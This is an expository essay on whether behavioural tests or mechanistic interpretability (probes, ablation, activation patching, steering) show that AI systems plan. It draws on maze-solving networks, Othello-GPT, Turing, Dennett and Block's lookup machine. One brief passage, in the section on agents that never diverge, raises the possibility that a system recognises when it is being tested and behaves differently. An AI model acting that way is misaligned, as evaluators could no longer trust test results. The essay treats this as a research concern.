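# Behavioural and mechanistic evidence for planning, imagination and attention in AI systems

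## The question and the two kinds of evidence

The words "planning", "imagination" and "attention" describe things that people and other animals do in their heads. Researchers now apply the same words to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but they disagree about what would justify doing so. Some think a well-designed test of what a system does can be enough. Others think one has to look at what happens inside the system between its input and its output. Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks, which acquire their procedures through training rather than having them written by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Anyone can then observe what the network does, but how it does it is often unknown.

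The disagreement is older than today's networks. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a judge, exchanging typed messages, could tell a machine from a person. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, reads that proposal as a decision about what kind of evidence counts, and argues that it has constrained AI research for seven decades. By contrast, Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the current methods for finding beliefs or intentions inside language models (networks that learn to predict text) are too fragile to do what researchers want.

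An agent that sees a whole maze at the start and reaches the exit without a wrong turn may have planned its route by comparing several before it moved. It may instead have memorised the moves from the same maze in training, or it may have a habit, such as turning towards the exit wherever it can, that happens to work here. The path is the same in every case. A behavioural test uses only the system's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down, to choose between these explanations. For example, the experimenter can change the maze and see what the agent does. Mechanistic evidence comes from the network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

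### Working definitions

Planning is choosing what to do by first working out where the available courses of action would lead. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and can try out alternatives on it (recounted in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Imagination is producing and using a representation of something absent from the system's current inputs. Attention is selecting some of the available information for further processing at the expense of the rest. There are rival accounts of imagination and attention, but these definitions are enough to start with.

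Planning, imagination and attention each seem to describe how a result comes about. A commuter may choose a road by comparing it with another, which is planning, or take the same road out of habit. Someone who says how many windows their house has may have pictured the rooms and counted, or may remember the number from ordering blinds. Someone who can repeat the voice on their left but not the one on their right may have attended to the left one, or may be deaf in the right ear.

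The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses to solve it, meaning its process and representations. In his scheme, "planning", "imagination" and "attention" describe the algorithm. Inferring an algorithm from behaviour is risky, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes a case where the inference has weakened. Cognitive scientists took certain behaviour as evidence that people think with symbolic systems, but neural networks now produce similar behaviour.

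Even when a word names an inner process, behaviour can be good evidence for it. Edward Tolman reported in 1948 that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. He concluded from their behaviour, without examining their brains, that they form a "cognitive map".

### What a system does, what it encodes, and what that causes

Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence into levels and illustrate them with a story from developmental psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to the green one. At the behavioural level, researchers ask a language model where Maxi will look for the chocolate and score the answer. This works with any system, even one whose weights are secret, and lets researchers compare its scores with human ones. But a model may answer "the blue one" because it keeps track of Maxi's belief, because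 its training data included a copy of the test, or because of some cue in the wording. Changing the story, for instance by giving the cupboards transparent doors, rules out some of these explanations.

At the representational level, researchers ask what the activations encode, for example whether they can read off where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. At the causal level, they change that encoded belief from blue to green and see whether the answer changes too. Van Duijn and colleagues use "mechanistic" only for the causal level, but the wider usage adopted above also covers decoding. They consider causal evidence the strongest kind for claims about cognition, but scarce. It requires access to the weights, which restricts most of the work to small models and narrow tasks. When a developer studies its own large model, outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment.

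The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) used probes to study a maze-solving transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers trained one probe for each side of each square in the maze, all on a single list of activations, and could reconstruct the maze's walls from the probes' predictions. The network's second layer already held this information.

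A probe can mislead in two ways. First, it may find information that the network contains but doesn't use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Second, a powerful probe may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. This worry arose over Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The first team to study it recovered the full board from its activations, but used fairly complex probes, which might have computed the board from simpler information. A later team found that very simple probes were enough if they labelled each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black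 or white. Both teams also edited the encoded board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

Such an edit is an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights made to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. A researcher might ablate a group of units in the maze agent to see whether it starts to walk into dead ends. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes a related but more selective method, in which researchers erased only the information about singular and plural from a language model's activations. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

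Activation patching replaces activations from one run of a model with those from a run on a different input. For example, researchers can save a language model's activations on "The capital of France is", then run the model on "The capital of Germany is" and replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer. Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction to change behaviour. When researchers subtract from a maze agent's activations what the goal's presence normally adds, the agent stops heading for the goal.

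Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran that last experiment in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network whose trainers had always put the goal, a piece of cheese, in the top-right corner region of the maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". So far this is behavioural evidence, and it is good evidence because it revealed a tendency to go to the corner that no test with the cheese in its old place could have shown.

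Inside the network, they found 11 channels (out of 128 at that layer) whose activations tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' values with values from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the decisive fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the network to the corresponding place in the maze. But moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than any of these edits, so the 11 channels cannot be the only part of the network that tracks the cheese. The experiments also test only what affects where the network goes, and leave open how it finds the way.

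*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports features in a transformer's activations that represented connections between maze squares. Switching these features on or off could make the network act as if the maze had changed, though adding a connection worked more consistently than removing one. This is evidence that the network uses an internal map, but it doesn't establish whether the network compares routes on that map.

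*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises many studies for finding a component that affects a model's behaviour and calling it a mechanism, without explaining what the component does or how the steps fit together. It cites work on factual recall in which researchers located layers that carry a fact, but editing those layers did not reliably change the fact.

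### What a capacity is, and what counts as evidence for it

Even if every experiment had come out perfectly, people could still disagree about whether the agent plans, because they may be answering different questions. The constitutive question is what planning consists in, and the evidential question is what would give us good reason to believe that a system plans.

*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores observed distances and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's law, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because he thinks performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode says that EQUATION does, because she treats the score as indirect evidence and cares about the internal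 structure that captures how time and distance depend on each other. They agree about every fact in the case, so more testing would not settle their disagreement.

Behavioural and internal evidence can both be useful, whether one takes planning to be an inner process or a pattern of behaviour. Tolman used shortcuts, a kind of behaviour, as evidence of an inner map. Someone who thinks planning is just a pattern of sensible behaviour across many situations still has a reason to examine a network's internals, since nobody can test every situation and the internals may help to predict behaviour in the untested ones. Mini and colleagues give this as their motive.

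There is a fair amount of agreement on the evidential question. Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, the underlying capacity, meaning that further facts can overturn it. Failure is likewise defeasible evidence that the capacity is missing. A child may fail the Maxi test because the question confuses her, and a language model may fail it because it cannot produce the required format, even though it assigns the right probabilities to the possible answers. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that a model may reproduce human behaviour in an experiment without the process that the experiment was meant to study, and recommends ablations and other interventions as a check.

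Evidence from a system's internals also depends on a view of what planning is. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner take from the philosophical literature three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that a system could plausibly have internal states that carry information and drive behaviour without having a mind or any genuine understanding of what those states are about. So even a successful intervention doesn't settle what else, if anything, planning requires.

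### A maze with ten doors

A toy example illustrates what different tests can establish. A maze has 10 doors, each open or shut. The agent sees all of them before it sets off and has to take the shortest route to the exit. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 layouts, and we assume each has a route to the exit.

The table agent stores a route for every layout and looks up the one it needs. The rule-of-thumb agent always takes the open door nearest the exit. Before moving, the search agent lists the squares it could reach in one step, then in two, and so on until the list includes the exit. It then follows the steps that lead there. By the working definition, only the search agent plans.

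The rule-of-thumb agent fails wherever the door nearest the exit opens onto a dead end. If this happens in one particular combination of three doors, the agent fails on one layout in eight, or 128 in all. It still has about a 7% chance of a perfect score on a test of 20 layouts drawn at random. An experimenter who suspects the rule can expose it with a single layout where it fails.

The table agent and the search agent both get all 1,024 layouts right, so their routes don't distinguish them when there are only ten doors. Adding an eleventh door does, because the search agent works on the new map as it did on the old one, while the table agent has no entry for it. This is a strong test, but a table of 2,048 entries would also pass it. Timing might help, since a search takes longer when the exit is far away, but a designer can build a delay into a table, and many networks do the same amount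 of computation for every input.

We can tell the search agent from the table agent by changing the steps between input and route. Halfway through a search, the search agent has a list of squares reached so far, and if we mark one of them as a dead end, the final route will avoid it. The table agent has no such list to change. Changing the internal record of door 4 from open to shut doesn't distinguish the agents, because both then go round the door: the search agent finds another route, and the table agent looks up a different row. This experiment shows that both use the record, but not whether they search or look up the route. The map-editing experiments on maze transformers have the same limit.

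The table also has a practical problem, which is its size. Each extra door doubles it. If a route takes 100 bytes to store and a computer can work out a million routes a second, the costs are these:

| Doors | Layouts | Storage | Time to fill the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 megabytes | a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 107 gigabytes | 18 minutes |
| 50 | about 1.1 million billion | 113 million gigabytes | 36 years |

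The search program hardly grows, and its work increases roughly with the number of squares and doors. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as trading memory for computation, and here the table soon needs an absurd amount of memory. So does Ned Block's imagined machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson considers such a table for conversations of up to 10²⁰ bits and notes that it would be finite but far too big for the observable universe. He reports an argument others have made that, to explain how a compact program could do as well as the table, we would have to suppose that the program has concepts, reasoning and much else that we expect of a mind. He finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to say whether it is right.

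If a small agent solves 50-door mazes with layouts picked at random, we know from its size alone that it has no complete table of routes. The cheese-seeking network has 3.5 million weights, far too few to store a separate route for each of even a billion layouts. But a rule of thumb is the shortest program of all, so only the trap layouts, not the agent's small size, can provide evidence against it. Size also doesn't rule out a mixture, with stored routes for layouts that were common in training and a rule of thumb for the rest. This mixture is probably the most likely rival to planning in a real network.

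## The case that behaviour is enough

People who think behaviour is enough mean different things by it. Some would replace the question of whether a machine thinks with a question about what it can do. Others say that believing or planning is just behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. Still others make the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of what goes on inside, and usually the best we have. An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others.

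### Turing's replacement

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. He argued that answering the original question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words would reduce it to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

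His sample questions include a simple chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent gives checkmate after 15 seconds, and takes about half a minute to answer the sum with 105621, which is 100 too low. A mistake like this may help a machine pass for human.

For Turing, doing well in the game was sufficient but not necessary. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose. He called this objection "a very strong one", but saw no need to worry about it if a machine could play well. He also wanted to allow for machines whose builders can't satisfactorily describe how they work because they built them largely by experiment, a description that fits today's neural networks fairly well.

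The game doesn't require the machine to reach its answers in a particular way. If planning means choosing by first working out where the options lead, then asking how well a machine scores in the game replaces the question of whether it plans without answering it. That is fine for someone who only wants a chess opponent, but not for someone who wants to know whether the opponent looked ahead.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

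The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour could answer the original question. He introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and defended it at greater length in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can calculate from its physical make-up. We can assume that it will do what its designer meant it to, which is how most of us predict an alarm clock. Or we can take what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For example, we say that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would lose its rook and doesn't want to.

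Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having them. This is the best-known form of interpretationism, the view that a system has a mental state if attributing that state best explains and predicts what the system does.

Dennett answers two objections to the strategy. The first is that it works on everything. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. The second objection is that whether something has beliefs would depend on the observer's ignorance, because a good enough physicist would never need the strategy. Dennett imagines Martians who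 can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions.

Dennett thought that the inside of a system mattered. If we want a thermostat to recognise shivering people, use facts about geography and buy its own fuel, we have to make it far more complicated inside. He expected that something like an internal language would turn out to explain human behaviour, but he thought one could doubt this without doubting that people have beliefs. He also held that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in guiding a system that we can already understand from the intentional stance. On this view, a maze agent's behaviour already shows that it knows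 its way, and researchers who find a map in its activations learn how it manages to.

According to dispositionalism, a closely related view, a system has a belief or desire if it is disposed to respond in the right ways across a range of situations, including ones that never arise. Eric Schwitzgebel has defended an account of this kind for belief. Friedman and Duede quote a similar list of dispositions for desire. A system that desires something tends to do what it believes will bring it about, to attend to reasons for having it, and to notice information relevant to it. The system needs enough of these dispositions, but not all of them. A list for planning might include taking a detour when the usual road is closed, and passing up a tempting first step that leads to a dead end.

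Pelczar goes further than either view requires, arguing in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

### From answering questions to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that the behaviour of language models is evidence of a full set of mental states. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, one that has beliefs and desires, makes plans and acts on them. The thesis does not cover consciousness.

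Their first premise is a set of everyday observations. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and gives the right answer. If we tell it that it has named the wrong author for a book, it acknowledges the mistake. If we ask for help planning a weekend in Paris, it suggests what to do and in what order.

The second premise connects these abilities to others. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions that serve its goals and answers that address questions can reason. If we grant that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, it is therefore hard to deny that it has a whole mind.

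Cappelen and Dever say that an action is strong evidence of an intention, and that it would take strong contrary evidence to change our minds. They don't say that these connections hold by definition, so despite its bold conclusion, their argument is about what it is reasonable to infer.

They regard two common replies as fallacies. The first is that ChatGPT is "just" autocomplete. They answer that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton, but it is still worth a hundred dollars. The second infers from a model's odd mistakes that it has no mind. They compare this to aliens with perfect memories concluding that humans are mindless because we can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

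The argument depends mostly on the observations, since someone who doubts that ChatGPT understands the question won't be persuaded by what follows from understanding it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, which is a reason not to take such observations at face value.

The argument is also weaker for planning than for belief. They mention planning in the observations and the conclusion, but not in any of the connections they list. In the Paris example, we observe an itinerary, which a model might produce by adapting the many that people have published, without working out where any alternative would lead. This wouldn't be planning by the working definition, though in ordinary English we might still say the model had "made a plan", as we would of a person who copied one from a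 guidebook.

### Other people and other animals

Cappelen and Dever remark that humans are black boxes too. If a neighbour moves his car, lays a sheet over the flower bed and then fetches a ladder and a tin of paint, we conclude, without scanning his brain, that he planned to paint the house. We treat animals much the same way, even when they are built very differently from us. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recounts how researchers looked for cognition first in animals such as primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees, ants and octopuses, and more recently in bacteria, plants and slime moulds. Anyone who insists on inspecting a machine's internals before crediting it with a plan needs to explain why machines should meet a stricter standard than people and animals.

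The argument from other minds shows that we can't make inspection a general condition for attributing plans, but it doesn't follow that the behaviour that convinces us about a neighbour should convince us about a machine. My neighbour has a brain like mine, and I know that I sometimes look ahead before I act, so it's likely even before I observe his behaviour that he does too. A language model isn't like me in that way, and its developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, including people's plans and their explanations of them, so it would often sound like a planner whether or not it was one.

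Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, base a rule on this difference. Under their "behavioural inference principle", we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They accept that showing that a machine carries out the same computations as a conscious brain could be sufficient, but deny that it is necessary. They argue that scientists arrived at their hypotheses about those computations by studying human behaviour, and that large language models are too opaque for anyone to check directly whether they carry them out.

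They express the inference with Bayes' rule, where C is the hidden property and B the behaviour:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B)

P(C) is how likely we thought the property was before seeing the behaviour. Palminteri and Wu set it at practically 1 for other people, very high for other primates, and low for language models. P(B) is how likely the behaviour was, with or without the property. Training on human text raises P(B), which weakens the evidence. They conclude that even the most sophisticated current models are very likely not conscious, so someone can put behaviour first without concluding that these models are conscious.

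They allow C to stand for "any other latent property", so the formula also works for planning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner would solve an unfamiliar maze 90% of the time and a non-planner 10% of the time. An observer who initially thinks an agent is 50% likely to be a planner should raise that estimate to 90% after one success. An observer who starts at 10% should raise it to 50%. But if similar mazes were common in training, a non-planner might succeed 60% of the time. Then, after one success, the first observer's estimate should rise only to 60%, and the second's to 14%.

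The principle requires an explicit hypothesis about the process behind the behaviour. In this respect it suits planning better than consciousness, because scientists agree much more about what a planning process would be than about what a conscious one would be. But that agreement also makes it easier to check for the process directly. Palminteri and Wu say that a direct check is possible where there is an agreed hypothesis and the system is transparent, and they give the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers wrote its search, so we don't have to infer from its moves that it searches.

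A neural network is less transparent than Deep Blue, but researchers have already read maps out of small maze networks and edited them. So the principle is most useful for large models whose weights outsiders can't see, and gives us little reason to stop at behaviour when a network is small and its weights are public. Palminteri and Wu would probably agree, since they count brain recordings as observable evidence and expect direct checks to become more feasible as researchers learn to explain models.

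### The objection to starting from the inside

Friedman and Duede defend behavioural evidence by criticising the alternative. They begin their May 2026 draft with the practical questions of how to steer a language model, when to trust it, how to predict it, and what, if anything, we owe it. Many researchers hope to answer these questions by finding the model's beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, these researchers list the features that mark a belief and look for an internal state that has them. If they find one, they conclude that the model has beliefs.

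For belief, one such list requires that the states are mostly true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide the model's output. Researchers look for these states by training probes on true and false sentences. An early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later work has found more general signals of truth, but Friedman and Duede have an objection that would apply even to a perfect probe. People often act on things they accept without believing them. An engineer may treat a bridge as unsafe when deciding whether to let lorries use it, then walk across it herself without hesitation. An internal state could meet all four requirements and still be acceptance rather than belief. To tell the two apart, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does.

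Some philosophers reply that our perfect access to a language model's internals makes up for having less behavioural evidence than we have for people. Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what a system desires. We would also need to know what it does when its options and surroundings change.

Friedman and Duede come closest to planning in their discussion of intention. When a model writes a rhyming couplet and seems to have settled on "hat" as the last word, the alternative "cat" can still influence how it completes the task. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that an intention involves. Friedman and Duede answer that people plan like this all the time, keeping a Plan B open and letting it affect how they carry out Plan A. The internal finding fits both readings, and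 they think only a broader view of the system's behaviour could decide between the two.

This argument draws on a general lesson from neuroscience, that observing natural behaviour can lead researchers to mechanisms they would otherwise miss. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid jamming each other's signals. Scientists had studied this response in detail using signals that covered the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism.

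For language models, Friedman and Duede propose treating conversation as the environment. Researchers would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools available and the conversation so far. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs, a question Friedman and Duede largely set aside.

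Their argument is persuasive against anyone who would infer a belief from a probe alone. But it doesn't show that behaviour is enough, and they don't claim it does. They want behavioural tests to guide the use of mechanistic tools. The rhyme example counts in favour of those tools, since few people reading the finished couplet would have guessed that "cat" had anything to do with it.

They also ask for "severe" tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the capacity in question. They then describe these as tests where failure almost certainly means that the capacity is absent, which is a different requirement. In the ten-door maze, a layout with a trap is a severe test in the first sense for the rule-of-thumb agent, which always walks into the trap, but not for the table agent, which always passes. A planner that misread one door could also fail, so failure wouldn't prove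 that an agent can't plan.

### Two agents that have never diverged

Suppose the table agent and the search agent work in a building where nobody will ever add an eleventh door. They have always taken the same routes as each other and always will. Someone who equates planning with actual behaviour has to say that both agents plan or that neither does.

A dispositionalist can distinguish the two agents because they already differ in what they would do, even if the difference never shows. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, because it would break if dropped. In the same way, the search agent would find its way through an eleventh door and the table agent wouldn't.

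The drawback of this answer is that it makes the facts about planning depend partly on the results of tests nobody has run. Testing an agent on every layout of a 50-door maze is as impractical as storing a route for each. Testing a random sample helps, but it can miss failures. An agent that fails on one layout in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 random layouts without a mistake, though it would fail on more than a trillion of the possible layouts. These odds apply only if the layouts the agent meets later come from the same source as those in the test.

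Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and see slow, piecemeal progress as a merit of their approach. Their caution is sensible when deciding whether to trust a system. But the dispositionalist also makes a claim about the untested contexts, and to support it we need some idea of why the agent succeeded in the tested ones. Evidence from its weights that it searches would give us a reason to expect it to cope with a new door. A dispositionalist can use this evidence without giving up the view, just as we can judge from its thinness that a glass is fragile without thinking that "fragile" means "thin".

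Behavioural testing is harder still if a system can tell when someone is testing it and behaves differently, a possibility that Friedman and Duede mention. More tests of the same kind won't show how the system behaves when no one is testing it, so the experimenter has to find a test that the system doesn't recognise.

The hardest case for a dispositionalist is a pair of agents that respond identically to every possible maze, although one compares routes and the other looks them up. The search agent and the table agent would be such a pair if the search agent could hold only ten doors in memory, so that it too failed on mazes with more than ten, and if both took equally long to answer. Block's conversation machine raises the same problem on a larger scale.

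The dispositionalist could give up the working definition and say that both agents plan. Or they could count responses to internal changes as relevant dispositions, such as the search agent's response to a dead end marked halfway through its search. This distinguishes the agents again, but it requires an intervention on their internal states, which no behavioural test could replace.

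## The case that internal processing decides

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls "psychologism". Under this doctrine, two systems could match in everything they do, and in everything they would or could do given different inputs, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

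### A machine that looks up every conversation

Block starts by building the best behavioural definition of intelligence he can. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

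Block therefore drops the judge and assumes for the sake of argument that we can define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent person might be paralysed or choose to play dumb. On the resulting definition, intelligence (at least in conversation) is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block offers his machine as a counterexample to the claim that anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent. The claim seems plausible, and because of it, an objection made by earlier critics of behaviourism, that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain, doesn't seem to carry over to intelligence.

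The number of different strings of sentences a person can type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. To keep the machine's personality consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

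The machine has a sensible reply to anything, so it satisfies the definition. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence, and that psychologism is true. He thinks the same method would work for a robot with eyes and limbs, as long as its senses can transmit only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time.

### Objections to the machine

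One objection is that the argument would rule out all artificial intelligence, because any machine's intelligence could be credited to its programmers. Block replies that a machine built to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as ours is our own despite our parents' efforts. But if the lookup machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess.

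Block says in a footnote that the machine's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on its replies having come from programmers. If a cosmic accident had produced the same machine, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. By this standard, a language model's intelligence depends on how it processes what it learned. People sometimes dismiss language models because they learned everything from human writing, but that fact alone doesn't show that they lack intelligence.

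A second objection is that the machine is too big to exist. Block considers a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He notes that the machine could save space by storing a tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. But on the same estimate, it would need 10⁷⁵ replies by the fifth question and 10⁹⁰ by the sixth, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

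In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) uses the laws of physics to work out the longest test a memorising machine could pass, given the limits on storage and the time signals take to travel. He reports in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

Block's main reply is that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold for every possible machine, including physically impossible ones. He credits Dennett with a better version of the objection, which redefines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This seems to exclude the lookup machine, but Block points out that anyone who adopts this definition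 also concedes psychologism, because the definition now includes a condition on how the system produces its replies. He is right, but the concession is small, because someone can accept it and still use behaviour to find out whether a system meets the condition.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its internal processes are the reason. He argues that its linguistic behaviour is deficient, and that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism.

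This objection works only if the machine's behaviour has a fault that the programmers couldn't fix. Block argues that being unable to discuss this morning's news isn't such a fault, because an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss it either, and the programmers could keep updating the strings. The fault might instead be that the programmers settled the machine's replies before anyone spoke to it. But nobody could discover that from a transcript, and calling it a fault in the behaviour concedes most of Block's point, because it counts how a reply is produced as part of behaviour.

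### What the argument proves about evidence

If Block's argument works, it proves that behaviour doesn't constitute intelligence, even if we include everything a system could do, but not that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. Suppose a fake diamond could in principle pass every test a jeweller has. Then passing the tests isn't what makes a stone a diamond, but if making such a fake would cost more than all the money in the world, a stone that passes is almost certainly real. Shieber makes a similar point about the Turing test. If intelligence requires something besides behaviour, passing the test can't logically guarantee intelligence, but the test can still reveal whether that other thing is present.

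For a system of realistic size, then, we can ignore the complete table and worry about smaller imitations. Block points out that people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Shieber's limit applies to machines that memorise everything, so it doesn't rule out this machine or one that combines stored routes with rules of thumb in a maze.

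The strength of behavioural evidence depends on the test. Weizenbaum's program did well in short, friendly chats but rarely fooled people for long when they set out to explore what it could do.

### Black-box tests of GPT-4

In 2023 a team at Microsoft reported that OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The team judged its answers to new tasks in mathematics, coding, law, psychology and other fields. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, calls this method "black-box interpretability" because it ignores the model's inner workings. He thinks it is the wrong way to show that a model is intelligent.

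He objects partly because the team borrowed tests from human and animal psychology. As with the neighbour's plans, our conclusions from such tests depend partly on known similarities between brains, and we know of no such similarities between brains and GPT-4.

His other complaint is that a model could be a mimic. It could follow a script, as Block's machine does, though Grzankowski accepts that new tasks help to exclude this. Or it could be flexible but insensitive to what its words mean. He illustrates this with an octopus, invented by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, though it has no idea what "coconut" means. Its replies might well expose it if a castaway asked for help with something entirely new. But when it handles a conversation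 well, we can't tell from the transcript alone whether it understands it.

Grzankowski proposes looking inside a system for symbols that it manipulates because of what they mean. He takes his account of meaning from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose an animal has a brain state that reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If it reaches up in that state, it gets fed, so through learning the state comes to trigger the reach. For Dretske, the state now represents the fruit, because its connection with fruit explains why it triggers the reach. An engineer can build a similar connection into a thermostat, but a neural network, like the animal, can acquire one by learning.

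Grzankowski then contrasts two networks, GPT-2 Small, a much smaller relative of GPT-4, and Othello-GPT. When a sentence begins with John and Mary going to the shops and stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small adds "Mary". Researchers traced this to a group of components that find the names, discard any name that occurs twice and output the remaining one. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it doesn't use information about who is giving what to whom. Othello-GPT impresses him more. If its encoding of the board guides its predictions because of what that encoding represents, he would count that as a real spark of intelligence.

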